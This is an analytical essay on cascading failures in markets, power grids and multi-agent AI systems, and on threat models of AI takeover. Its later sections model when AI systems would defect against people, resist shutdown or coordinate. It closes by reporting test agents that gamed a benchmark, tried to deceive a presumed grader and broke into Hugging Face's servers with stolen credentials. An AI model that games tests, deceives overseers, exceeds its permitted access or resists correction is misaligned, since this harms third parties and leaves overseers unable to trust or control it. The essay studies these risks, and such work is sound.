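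According to official figures quoted in Mother Jones (2010), by 2:45 the futures had dropped more than 5% in four and a half minutes. By then the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and investors selling for reasons of their own, including the company, had sold some 30,000 more than similar buyers had bought. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Slides from the SEC (2010), the regulator for shares, date the start of the rebound to that pause.

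Individual shares were still in trouble because many automated traders had stopped when prices moved so sharply, leaving hardly any buyers for some companies. According to the official report, as quoted by TraderPlanet, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from their values moments before. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell over 600 points within 15 minutes and finished the day down 347.

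The selling program followed its settings, and as far as the published findings show, the arbitrage programs did too. The fault was in using trading volume as a proxy for the number of willing buyers. The proxy worked on quiet days but failed when most of the volume came from machines passing the same contracts around. The cascade also reversed quickly because prices, unlike a ruined factory, can return to their old level.

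### Knight Capital in 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a mistake in installing software. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the mistake back nine years.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 engineers moved the part that counted how many shares Power Peg had already bought or sold, and did not test whether it would still stop when it should. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked. From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and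 nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth sent orders without stopping. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 19,000 per order. Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short. The trades moved prices by more than 10% in 37 stocks.

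Knight's engineers made the failure worse while trying to fix it. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, so incoming orders set off the old code on those servers too. The losses stopped growing only when Knight stopped sending orders. One of its accounts had a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the order system. Senior staff could see the position growing on a monitor, but the monitor relied on people to notice problems, ran late in heavy trading and did not display the limits.

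Little of this spread to other firms' systems, so Knight is a better example of amplification inside one firm than of a cascade. It shows how far an error can go before anybody interrupts it. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use the case to illustrate a formula:

expected loss = chance of failure × chance that a failure leads to harm × average severity

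Srivastava and Sah argue that organisations spend too much on making models more accurate, which lowers the chance of failure, and too little on lowering the chance that a failure leads to harm. They equate the chance of harm with the chance that the system carries out a faulty decision before anyone catches it, which was close to one at Knight. Their formula assumes that more automation does not change how often a system fails, and they have not yet tested it on data. It resembles the cascade model in that checks that catch a bad output before a dependent acts on it also lower that model's q.

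### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity in under half a minute. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives most of the sequence of events in its press summary, and *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) adds the last step.

| Time | Event |
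|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops exporting power to France |

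Spain had lost about 2.5 gigawatts of generation by 12:33:18, including many smaller units, roughly what two large nuclear reactors produce.

The cascade spread through rising voltage. When the voltage on a grid gets too high, protective equipment disconnects generators to save them from damage. But many Spanish generators were also holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. Each one that disconnected stopped absorbing it, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. In the model's terms, every failure raised q for the generators still running.

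Operators had unintentionally helped to create these conditions. Around midday they damped oscillations, which are slow swings of power across the grid, by switching on extra lines and reducing the flow to France. This left lines lightly loaded, which raises the voltage. Spain also had devices called shunt reactors that lower the voltage, but staff had to switch them by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of that capacity was on, and staff could not connect the rest in time because the first and third disconnections were only 20 seconds apart.

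The automatic defences cut off customers, as designed. That is the right response when a grid has too little generation, but here the voltage was too high, so cutting demand could not stop the blackout. The panel concluded that the blackout had no single root cause. It also found that Spain permitted voltages close to the level at which generators disconnect, that many renewable plants did not adjust to changes in voltage, and that the protective settings on many generators did not meet the rules or suit the grid.

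Gouverneur, presenting the panel's earlier factual findings, described the day as typical of spring for renewable generation. The Sun Malaysia reported that Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said nothing pointed to a cyberattack. A society might therefore reach Christiano's vulnerable period without a war or disaster to mark it.

Outside Spain and Portugal, the cascade briefly disrupted a small part of south-west France, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* records no significant disturbance elsewhere in Europe. Still, heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports that at least seven people died from indirect consequences of the blackout, three of them from carbon monoxide produced by emergency generators.

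### Errors passed between language-model agents

Engineers can set limits on voltage and trading volume because both are numbers. Language-model systems that carry out tasks in several steps, called *agents*, often pass each other ordinary text, and it is harder to set a limit that catches a mistake in a confidently worded paragraph.

In 2025 Jen-tse Huang and colleagues tested how much damage one faulty agent does to a group. They introduced mistakes into an agent's work in six small multi-agent systems, on code generation, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Groups in which one agent directed others that also talked to each other lost 5.5% of their performance on average. The two other arrangements, a chain and a group of equals, lost up to 23.7%. Adding an agent dedicated to reviewing and correcting messages corrected up to 96.4% of the errors.

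Also in 2025, another team, led by Yubin Kim, compared a single agent with four ways of organising several agents, across 180 combinations of model, task and structure. Agents that worked separately, without exchanging messages or checking one another, amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a central agent coordinated the work. The larger figure reflects a group producing more output with nobody catching the mistakes, rather than errors spreading from one agent to another.

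Both experiments gave small teams set tasks with known answers. A reviewer in such a team only reviews, whereas an agent in a supply chain would have to notice an error while doing its own job. The reviewer may also have the same blind spots as the agents it checks, as Goel and colleagues found with automated judges. The results support the idea that checks can keep R low among language-model agents, but we can't infer from them what R would be among thousands of companies.

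### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. He had studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling water because another reading suggested that the reactor had too much.

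Perrow identified two properties that make a system dangerous in this way. *Interactive complexity* means that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. *Tight coupling* means that one event quickly follows another, with little slack and few chances to stop. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely ruins the rest. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple enough for its workers to see what has gone wrong. A system with both properties will eventually produce a combination of small failures that its operators can't understand in time. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system works, not because they are frequent.

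He also thought that safety devices could make matters worse by adding complexity. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) describes evidence for this from a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents by Rayo and colleagues. Connections between automated systems on an aircraft spread failures that would otherwise have been isolated. Some systems compensated for another system's fault, which hid it from the pilots until the aircraft was harder to recover. Hidden links could also turn a backup into a single point of failure.

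Systems engineers have since developed similar ideas. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that accidents come from inadequate control of a whole system, and that a system containing AI can become dangerous even when every component behaves as intended. The framework so far covers a simple arrangement with one controller, with networks of many AI agents left to future work.

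The Flash Crash fits this view well, since it didn't require any part to fail. The blackout fits only partly, because some generators had the wrong settings. Knight hardly fits, because it was an ordinary case of carelessness. The SEC judged that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, argued against Perrow that organisations can run complex, tightly coupled systems very safely. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, and credited their good safety records to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of letting the person closest to a problem make the decision, whatever their rank. The political scientist Scott Sagan later compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found enough close calls to make him more pessimistic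 than the Berkeley group, though none had ended in an accidental nuclear explosion.

The European grid is evidence for the optimists. Equipment on a continental grid fails all the time, yet ENTSO-E called the 2025 blackout the most severe in over 20 years, so R must normally be well below 1. Woods likewise points to a stream of incidents in digital services that staff handle before they become outages. The aviation study found that flight crews played a central part in resolving failures, mainly by changing which automated systems were in use.

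I think the optimists are right about failures that engineers have seen before, but that this is less comforting for AI, because new AI systems will probably fail in unfamiliar ways for some time. The blackout was the first of its kind in Europe, and it got past defences that engineers had built for a different kind of failure. The containment that Woods describes also relies on people who understand the automation well enough to rearrange it, and Christiano's story is set after machines have taken over much of that work.

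### Circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* stops activity automatically when a measurement passes a limit, so nobody has to work out what has gone wrong first. After the Flash Crash, the SEC and the main US exchanges introduced one for individual shares. It halted trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved 10% or more within five minutes (Gordon, 2010, *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'*). During the crash, about 30 of those shares fell by at least that much in five minutes.

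The five-second pause in the futures market is the best evidence that this works, although one episode can't show what would have happened without it. In Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC come back to the flash crash*, CME's chief executive credits the pause with giving the market a chance to find buyers. He was not a neutral judge of his own exchange's safeguard, but the regulators' timing of the rebound is consistent with his account.

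A breaker protects whatever it is attached to but may harm everyone else. The equipment that disconnected Spanish generators protected each one from damage, but together the disconnections brought down the grid. Trading firms that paused their programs during the Flash Crash limited their own losses but left the market without buyers. The breakers that helped either stopped a whole market at once or cut the connection between two networks. If every company gave its AI agents a separate shutdown rule, a crisis could set off thousands of shutdowns in the same hour, and the companies' customers would experience them as failures.

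Circuit breakers also need a safe state to stop in. A stock exchange can close for five minutes with little harm, but an air defence system or an intensive care unit can't. For services like these, a breaker has to hand control to a backup, such as a simpler program or a trained crew, and somebody has to keep that backup ready.

Finally, the circuit breaker has to work when it trips. The programs in the Flash Crash had no way to trade in a paused market and no reason to look for one. An influence-seeking system might have both. In Christiano's example of a law-enforcement system that resists being shut down, the trouble starts when people try to turn it off.

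## Whether the systems break down or turn against people

How a mass failure ends depends a good deal on why the systems failed, and *What failure looks like* gives two different reasons in consecutive paragraphs. A program that has malfunctioned stays off once an engineer switches it off, but an influence-seeking system might have copied itself elsewhere first, or persuaded somebody to switch it back on.

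Christiano describes two kinds of failure. In defection, influence-seekers turn against people because they expect to gain more from a catastrophe than from good behaviour. In breakdown, systems "go off the rails" after a local shock. That phrase could describe a delivery system that misreads a road closure or one that seizes the depot, and Christiano doesn't say which he had in mind.

### What each mechanism needs

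Breakdown requires shared brittleness, meaning that the systems work well only within some range of conditions and their ranges have roughly the same limits. If many hospitals use triage systems trained on records from years without an epidemic, for example, all of these systems may send the wrong patients home when one arrives. The systems can fail together without detecting one another's failures, and none gains anything by failing.

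Defection requires much more of a system than breakdown does. Its goals have to reach past its task, since a system that schedules trains for the coming week has no use for influence next year unless it cares about something beyond the week's timetable. It also has to understand its position well enough to notice that obedience no longer serves those goals. If it behaved well until then because doing so served its own goals, it comes close to being a *schemer*, an AI system that hides its goals and behaves well in training and use in order to pursue them later.

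| | Breakdown | Defection |
|---|---|---|
| What the systems have in common | A weakness that appears in unfamiliar conditions | Goals that reach past the task, and a reason to act at the same time |
| What a shock does | Creates conditions that training didn't cover | Changes what each system stands to gain or lose |
| Behaviour afterwards | Erratic, often to nobody's benefit | Competent, and likely to preserve the system's control |
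| Response to repair | Shutdown or retraining usually works | The system may resist or hide |

The two kinds of failure also need different precautions. Engineers can look for brittleness by running systems through simulated disasters, but a system seeking influence would have reason to pass such a test. Greater capability would probably make breakdowns rarer but could make defection easier.

Systems that break down and systems that turn against people might be hard to tell apart for a while. Christiano's example of an automated company that runs off with the money could describe a system whose proxy for good business has broken down, or one that had stopped pursuing the proxy long before. He wrote that no clean line separates these cases.

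Breakdown could also make defection easier. Suppose that 50 of a country's 1,000 systems are influence-seekers and the other 950 are merely brittle. If a shock disables 600 of the brittle ones, the influence-seekers go from 5% of the working systems to 12.5%. If it disables 900, they make up half, just by continuing to work. Officials short of functioning systems would then have good reason to give more responsibility to those still working, including the influence-seekers. This is probably the most charitable way to connect Christiano's two paragraphs, since it requires only a few influence-seekers. But it assumes that they stay competent in conditions strange enough to break nearly everything else, which would be odd if all the systems had the same training.

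### Whether influential systems would risk a catastrophe

In a comment on *What failure looks like*, Richard Ngo doubted the part of the story in which the systems defect. He argued that the influence-seeking systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another and to strengthen whatever prevents catastrophes. He compared them to world leaders. If every leader launched a coup at the same moment, the world might well be unable to recover, and this may already be true today, yet nobody expects it to happen. Ngo thought simultaneous coups would become likely only if the leaders had strong ways to coordinate and to bind one another, even after the catastrophe.

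He objects to Christiano's step from the claim that people could not recover to the claim that the systems' incentives have changed. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Being unable to recover makes a failure more dangerous, but it doesn't give the systems a reason to cause one, just as having no fire brigade nearby makes a house more dangerous to live in but doesn't give its occupants a reason to set it alight.

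Wei Dai said he wasn't sure either, but suggested how the incentives might change. A catastrophe might give systems with enough influence a faster or surer way to gain more than working within the rules would. The systems might expect people to organise eventually and take back what they had lost. They might also expect to seize people's resources in the confusion, or expect people to give them extra power to deal with the emergency.

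Dai also denied that mass defection needs strong coordination, citing China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders made themselves independent rulers. He thought most of today's world leaders, especially in rich democracies, don't attempt coups because they can't think of anything to do afterward that they would prefer to using the power they already have.

The Chinese case fits his argument fairly well. Historians usually date the era from 1916, when President Yuan Shikai died and left no central authority that could reliably pay or punish the commanders. They all learned of his death at about the same time, and each could see that the others had less reason to stay loyal. But the commanders spent much of the next twelve years fighting one another, which somewhat supports Ngo's point that influential defectors have a lot to lose. They also began with armies of their own, while an AI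 system that runs a payroll has nothing comparable.

Ngo replied that the key issue was whether systems that could cause a catastrophe, and would benefit from it, could coordinate while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, but fairly easy if each had about as much as a country. Dai asked whether AI systems wouldn't eventually become that powerful if alignment remained unsolved. Otherwise, he said, they would probably leave people alone only because they expected to end up with most of the universe anyway, which he considered almost as bad.

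Ngo's answer was "Probably, but I'm pretty uncertain about this." It depended on details such as whether attack is easier than defence, how many powerful systems are mostly aligned, whether influence-seekers are willing to gamble, and what rules they set up among themselves. He mainly questioned whether things would go wrong in this way, rather than whether they would go wrong at all. He became less confident in the scenario when he later returned to the essay for examples of influence-seeking systems to quote. He complained that he could not tell from the cascade passage what the automated systems would be doing. He wanted to know whether they would need to control armies or basic infrastructure, and how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time.

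Neither man settled the question, but they narrowed it. In both accounts, whether a system does best to defect depends on how many others it expects to join.

### A threshold for joining in

Suppose that a system gets 1 unit of whatever it values if it keeps cooperating with people. If it defects and enough others join in, it gets 5. If too few join, people defeat it and it loses 10. (These numbers are illustrative.) Let p be the chance, as the system sees it, that enough others join. Defecting is then worth 5p − 10(1 − p) on average, which is more than 1 when

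p > (1 + 10) / (5 + 10) = 73%

Suppose a shock cuts the value of cooperating from 1 to −2, for instance because the system expects people to replace it when the emergency is over. Defecting then only has to be worth more than −2, so the threshold becomes (−2 + 10) / 15, or 53%. Other changes move the threshold much further.

| Situation | Value of cooperating | Gain if enough others join | Loss if too few join | Threshold |
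|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 1 | 5 | 10 | 73% |
| Shock makes cooperation unattractive | −2 | 5 | 10 | 53% |
| The same shock also weakens punishment | −2 | 5 | 4 | 22% |
| Crisis makes people reward the systems more | 3 | 5 | 10 | 87% |
| System already has a great deal of influence | 4 | 5 | 10 | 93% |

Ngo's objection corresponds to the last row. A system that does very well under existing institutions should defect only if it is almost certain that others will too, and if cooperating were worth more than 5, it should never defect. Dai's replies imply either a lower value for cooperating or a higher gain from a catastrophe. The table also shows that a shock doesn't always favor defection. In a war, a government might give its automated systems more resources and more freedom, which would make cooperating more attractive.

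A public event can align the systems' choices even if they never communicate. Suppose each system initially sees a 60% chance that others would join it in defecting. That is below the 73% threshold, so all of them cooperate. A shock then lowers the threshold to 53%, and 60% becomes enough to defect. Each system can also infer that the others saw the same event and face the same lower threshold, so it should raise its estimate above 60%, which strengthens its reason to defect. Monitoring every message between the systems would reveal no coordination. A private setback of the same size, such as one owner deciding to scrap one system, would have much less effect because the other systems wouldn't know about it and would have no new reason to defect.

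Attempts to reduce society's dependence on AI could therefore backfire. If influence-seeking systems already exist, a government that announces a plan to replace them all could give them all a reason to act at the same time, since Dai suggests that systems might act because they expect people to take back control. Reformers might do better to replace the systems gradually, or to offer them something they value for cooperating, though gradual replacement would give scheming systems more time to prepare.

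The example assumes most of what a sceptic would dispute. The 5 represents how much the system values the world it would live in after a successful takeover, the −10 represents how bad defeat would be for it, and p reflects its forecast of what other systems will choose. A crop-forecasting model that fails in a drought has no such preferences and makes no such forecast. The threshold therefore explains how strategic systems could act together without a conspiracy, but it gives no reason to think training will produce strategic systems.

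### When seeking power pays

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines those assumptions in the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He asks when an AI system would "go rogue", meaning seek power in ways people did not intend, and sorts the conditions into three groups.

- *Agency.* The system has to make plans and act on them, carry a plan through instead of dropping it halfway, and consider plans that involve going rogue.
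- *Motivation.* It has to care about results in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to benefit from stealing extra computing power.
- *Incentives.* Given its options and everything it cares about, going rogue has to be better than the best alternative.

Carlsmith thinks AI companies will probably produce the agency and most of the motivation, because they want systems that can run a business or do a week of programming alone. He is less sure about time horizons, since few customers need a system that plans indefinitely far ahead. He is least sure about the incentives, which he thinks writers on AI risk have often neglected.

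To analyse them, he compares a system's best rogue plan with its best ordinary option. Four things matter besides the chance of success: how satisfied the system is with the ordinary option, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how much it dislikes a failed attempt. He gives the example of an employee who has a 50% chance of getting away with stealing $10 million from her company. Even if she succeeded, she would have to lie, steal, and spend her life abroad under another name. Many people would stay honest even though they would like the money.

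The third factor, which Carlsmith calls inhibition, is missing from the threshold example. If the system dislikes the necessary lying and sabotage by an amount equal to 2 units, the threshold under normal conditions rises from 73% to 87%. At 4 units it reaches 100%, so the system never defects. After the shock, a system with the same strong dislike still needs to be 80% sure of company. (Carlsmith doesn't assume that AI systems calculate averages in this way, so the figures show only the direction of the effect.)

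These considerations don't matter if a system has an overwhelming advantage, as in older stories about a single superintelligent machine. Failure is then so unlikely that the system can ignore what it would lose by failing. It also has so many routes to power that it will probably find one it doesn't mind. Even a slight preference for having control would be enough. Christiano's systems are not in this position, because each is one of many and its success depends on the others. If power is useful for almost any goal, it still doesn't follow that they would defect, because defecting also has to be worth the risk, given what they already have.

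According to Carlsmith, a story about many AI systems also needs more explanation than a story about one. If the systems coordinate, it needs an explanation of how they do so, why they join with each other rather than make a deal with some group of people, and why cooperating is worthwhile when partners with different goals must share the gains. In the threshold example, if a system had to give up 2 of its 5 units to its partners, the threshold would rise from 73% to 85%. If the systems act separately, the story needs an explanation of why they all turn against people within the same short period. When one company's model goes rogue and people use another company's model to stop it, they lose control only if the second model also turns before they have dealt with the first.

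He sees two answers to the question of timing. A war, a disaster or some other breakdown of order could change the incentives of many systems at once, as Christiano suggested. Or one system could make a visible attempt, and the others might join because they expect a share of the gains, or because its defeat would leave them worse off. In the second case, a lone system that misjudges its chances could set off either a general revolt or a crackdown that shows the rest why they should have stayed loyal.

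Coordination is easier among copies of one model, because they will probably have similar motives and respond alike to the same news. A copy could reasonably treat its own decision as evidence of what the others will decide. But copies may still not share a common aim. Carlsmith points out that each might want power for itself, as the clones of a ruthless egoist would.

He concludes that people are probably heading for a situation in which AI systems could permanently disempower them unless people manage to restrict the systems or the systems choose not to. He does not conclude that the systems would choose to. Ordinary training might leave them quite uninterested in a 1% chance of world domination that required a lot of lying and killing, even if some part of their motivation would benefit from it. On his analysis, people could therefore try to prevent a takeover by making rogue plans less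 likely to work or by making the ordinary option better by the system's own standards.

### Habits in place of hidden goals

Since defection requires so much, it matters whether a catastrophe could happen without it. Suppose a trained AI system has no plan of its own, only habits: it finishes tasks, holds on to the computing power it needs, trusts messages from other agents, and finds ways around obstacles. Each habit survived training because it tended to raise the system's score, and under ordinary conditions the habits work well together.

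Then a cyberattack takes half the country's data centres offline, and thousands of copies react the same way, each reserving spare capacity for its own task. When an official tries to reclaim that capacity, each copy treats the command as an obstacle and works around it. No system is plotting anything, yet the government can't get its computers back. Shoppers can empty shelves in a similar way when they hear a rumour of a shortage and each take a little extra.

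In this picture, the systems act together because their habits are correlated, so they need no strategy. A system acting out of habit doesn't first need to be 53% sure that others will join it, so neither Ngo's objection nor the threshold applies. The systems also have nothing to conceal during training.

Selection could strengthen such habits. If firms copy whichever systems control the most resources, the habit of holding on to resources will spread, whether or not any system has that as a goal. Christiano wrote that his concern about influence-seeking does not depend on a detailed story about machine learning. In his account, the reasoning could happen in one computer or across an economy of interacting agents, and the trial and error could be automatic or done by engineers adjusting an automated company.

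Some evidence suggests that current models are more like bundles of habits than schemers. Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, and it responded differently in nearly every attempt. A system this inconsistent about its own shutdown is unlikely to be scheming. They also trained networks of increasing size to imitate a simple optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As the networks grew, random variation came to account for most of their remaining errors.

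As with random blunders, the inconsistency matters less if there are many copies, because a large number of them could still resist a shutdown at the same time. Also, Hägele and colleagues mostly used tasks with known answers, which probably would not have revealed a goal that mattered only once a takeover was possible.

There is an equally strong case that habits cannot replace goals after the first few days. People would respond in the data centres by cutting the power, changing the passwords, reinstalling old software, or tricking the systems with false messages. A fixed habit fails against some of these measures, and people can repeat whichever ones work. The habits would also conflict, since copies that hoard the same servers leave each other short. To stay in control for months, the systems would have to notice and counter each measure while keeping power stations and chip factories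 running. Some writers who have compared stories of AI takeover find it hard to imagine that systems that plan worse than people could take control of the future. They think that without large-scale goals, AI would be more likely to produce disorganised breakdowns or tamper with its own reward signal.

If a set of habits could defeat every countermeasure, it would amount to a goal. An observer could predict the systems' next move by assuming that they wanted to stay in control, and their lack of an explicit plan would make little practical difference. On this argument, habits produce either a serious accident that people can repair or a form of goal-seeking.

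Christiano accepted part of this in a discussion with Ngo under the post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*. Ngo had brought up Facebook's news feed, which he thought pushed the world towards political polarisation without being an agent. Christiano compared its effect to that of a toaster, which steers the world towards more toast, though a better toaster would only make better toast. The news feed relies on an accidental link between what it shows people today and how they vote years later, so improving it wouldn't give it more control over the future. He contrasted this with A/B testing, in which a company tries several versions of something and keeps the most successful. Running such tests on more people and over longer periods would push the future towards whatever the company was selecting for. He agreed that non-agentic reasoning is no cause for concern if "agentic"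 covers everything that steers the future.

He didn't accept that the systems need any particular goal. He called himself "pretty agnostic" on whether AI would pursue the measurable objectives from its training, unrelated values that arose along the way, or some mixture. He also thought that a model trained on tasks lasting up to 100 days could plausibly plan over 10,000, as people do when they care about a legacy that evolution never selected for directly. If he is right, developers could accidentally turn a bundle of habits into a long-term planner. Carlsmith's argument about what companies want to sell supports the same conclusion. The inconsistency of today's models would then be weak evidence about later systems.

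The defender of habits can still reply that a catastrophe could happen without any system ending up in control. If people depend on automated systems deeply enough, they may be unable to restore food and electricity supplies even when nothing opposes them. But the outcome would then depend on how well society can recover, and the reply would give up Christiano's claim that sophisticated influence-seekers remain in charge afterwards.

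Researchers could partly distinguish habits from goals by blocking the misbehaviour. If a system hoards servers and researchers remove its access to them, the hoarding should mostly stop if it is a habit. A system that aims to gain computing power should look for it elsewhere, perhaps in a way it has never used before. The test is informative only if the system keeps seeking computing power, because a scheming system that recognised the test would stop too.

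## What many copies of one model have done together

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them were copies of one model. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. This is the best-documented case so far of many AI systems misbehaving together, because the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked and investigators later read it.

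On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a second account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had access to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report but did not pay them. When they write that an agent believed or wanted something, they mean that it wrote this in its reasoning.

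### From a test to an attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It turned off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. Each agent had its own closed environment without direct internet access.

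Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. All the environments fetched software from the same internal service, and some agents noticed traces of other agents there and started leaving them messages. Three hours after the first message on what became the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July.

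The agents found a general cheat in less than four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so an agent could produce the right answer without breaking into anything. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. They spent days trying to deceive this grader, although OpenAI was not running such a check and they could have submitted the flags for full marks.

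Quiz experiments measure this kind of shared error on a smaller scale. The agents had read the same paper, most of them ran on the same model, and they passed the mistake on to newcomers through the board. Some warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, because they thought seeing it would disqualify them.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the effort to fool the grader. On 9 July an agent noticed that Hugging Face hosted a restricted dataset of earlier attempts at a similar benchmark, and asked on the board whether anyone had login credentials. The next day another agent found some exposed on the internet. Early on 11 July the same agent read files on a Hugging Face server, and by that afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's machines. They eventually ran commands on 41 machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

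Nobody had planned this when the board began. One agent organised much of the earlier cheating research, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The main coordinators of the attack were other agents, which took on that role after the first break-in had succeeded.

### How participation spread

About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed that it could read files on the server. The share rose above 90% within hours. New arrivals joined quickly, and by the afternoon of 11 July most of the messages on the board were about Hugging Face.

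This cascade spread news of success, unlike those in power grids and share markets. When one agent succeeded, everybody who read the board learned of it, so the success worked much like the public event in the threshold example. Besides changing the agents' expectations, the cascade let latecomers start from the methods and stolen credentials that the first agents had shared.

About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board took part. Wijk and colleagues do not explain why the other 500 didn't, but few of them seem to have refused, judging by the paper's other figures. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, over 90% joined in, so at most about 50 of the abstainers came from this group. The other 450 or so were on the board at other times or had only just found it. Some had probably finished before the attack began, and others may have arrived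 when it was nearly over.

The investigators quote one agent that refused outright after recognising malicious activity. Another agent had obtained access that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. It did neither, on ethical grounds, but kept using stolen credentials. Many others noted that the attack was outside their task but continued.

Agents could also restrain each other through the board. One agent found that it could send email from a hacked machine and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first it asked for consent on the board. A second agent, which had probably joined the attack itself, vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. So the agents shared some limits, which ruled out deceiving a researcher by email but did not stop them from breaking into the company that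 stored his data.

The proportion of attackers is much smaller if one counts every agent that OpenAI launched. Even if there were only 20,000, the 700 would be 3.5%. Most agents never found the board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part when the task was harder and when they did more reasoning. It also found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one, and the agents that misbehaved together had mostly been stuck on unsolved tasks first.

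### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues used AI to label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
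| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. When the AI picked one main reason for each agent, it labelled about 60 as trying to understand the grader and about 30 as looking for solutions or other agents' attempts. This differs somewhat from OpenAI's account, in which the agents were mainly looking for answers to steal. The two motives are hard to separate because a record of an earlier attempt could help with either. On both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

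Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for this analysis, and about 5% of the attackers were copies of that model. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had been plainly malicious and deceptive. Its summaries may therefore make the attackers' motives look more innocent than they were. Automated judges in other experiments have also been biased towards models that resemble them.

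The agents also took risks for one another. Some experiments could only work if an agent gave up its own chance of passing, for instance by deliberately crashing the program it was supposed to break into. "Recruiters" looked for agents that had little time left or believed that seeing the flag had disqualified them, and pressured them to volunteer. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

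This fits Richard Ngo's argument that systems with a lot to lose won't gamble on a catastrophe. An agent with an impossible task gained almost nothing by working honestly, and one that thought it had already failed lost nothing by being caught. In the threshold example, an agent in that position would join even if it thought success was unlikely. But the agents didn't behave as if they were weighing whether a joint plan was worth joining. Joe Carlsmith had asked how AI systems with separate goals would agree to share the gains from working together. These agents mostly shared their discoveries without asking for anything in return, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding. One agent explained why it carried on with the words "task impossible, peers doing it".

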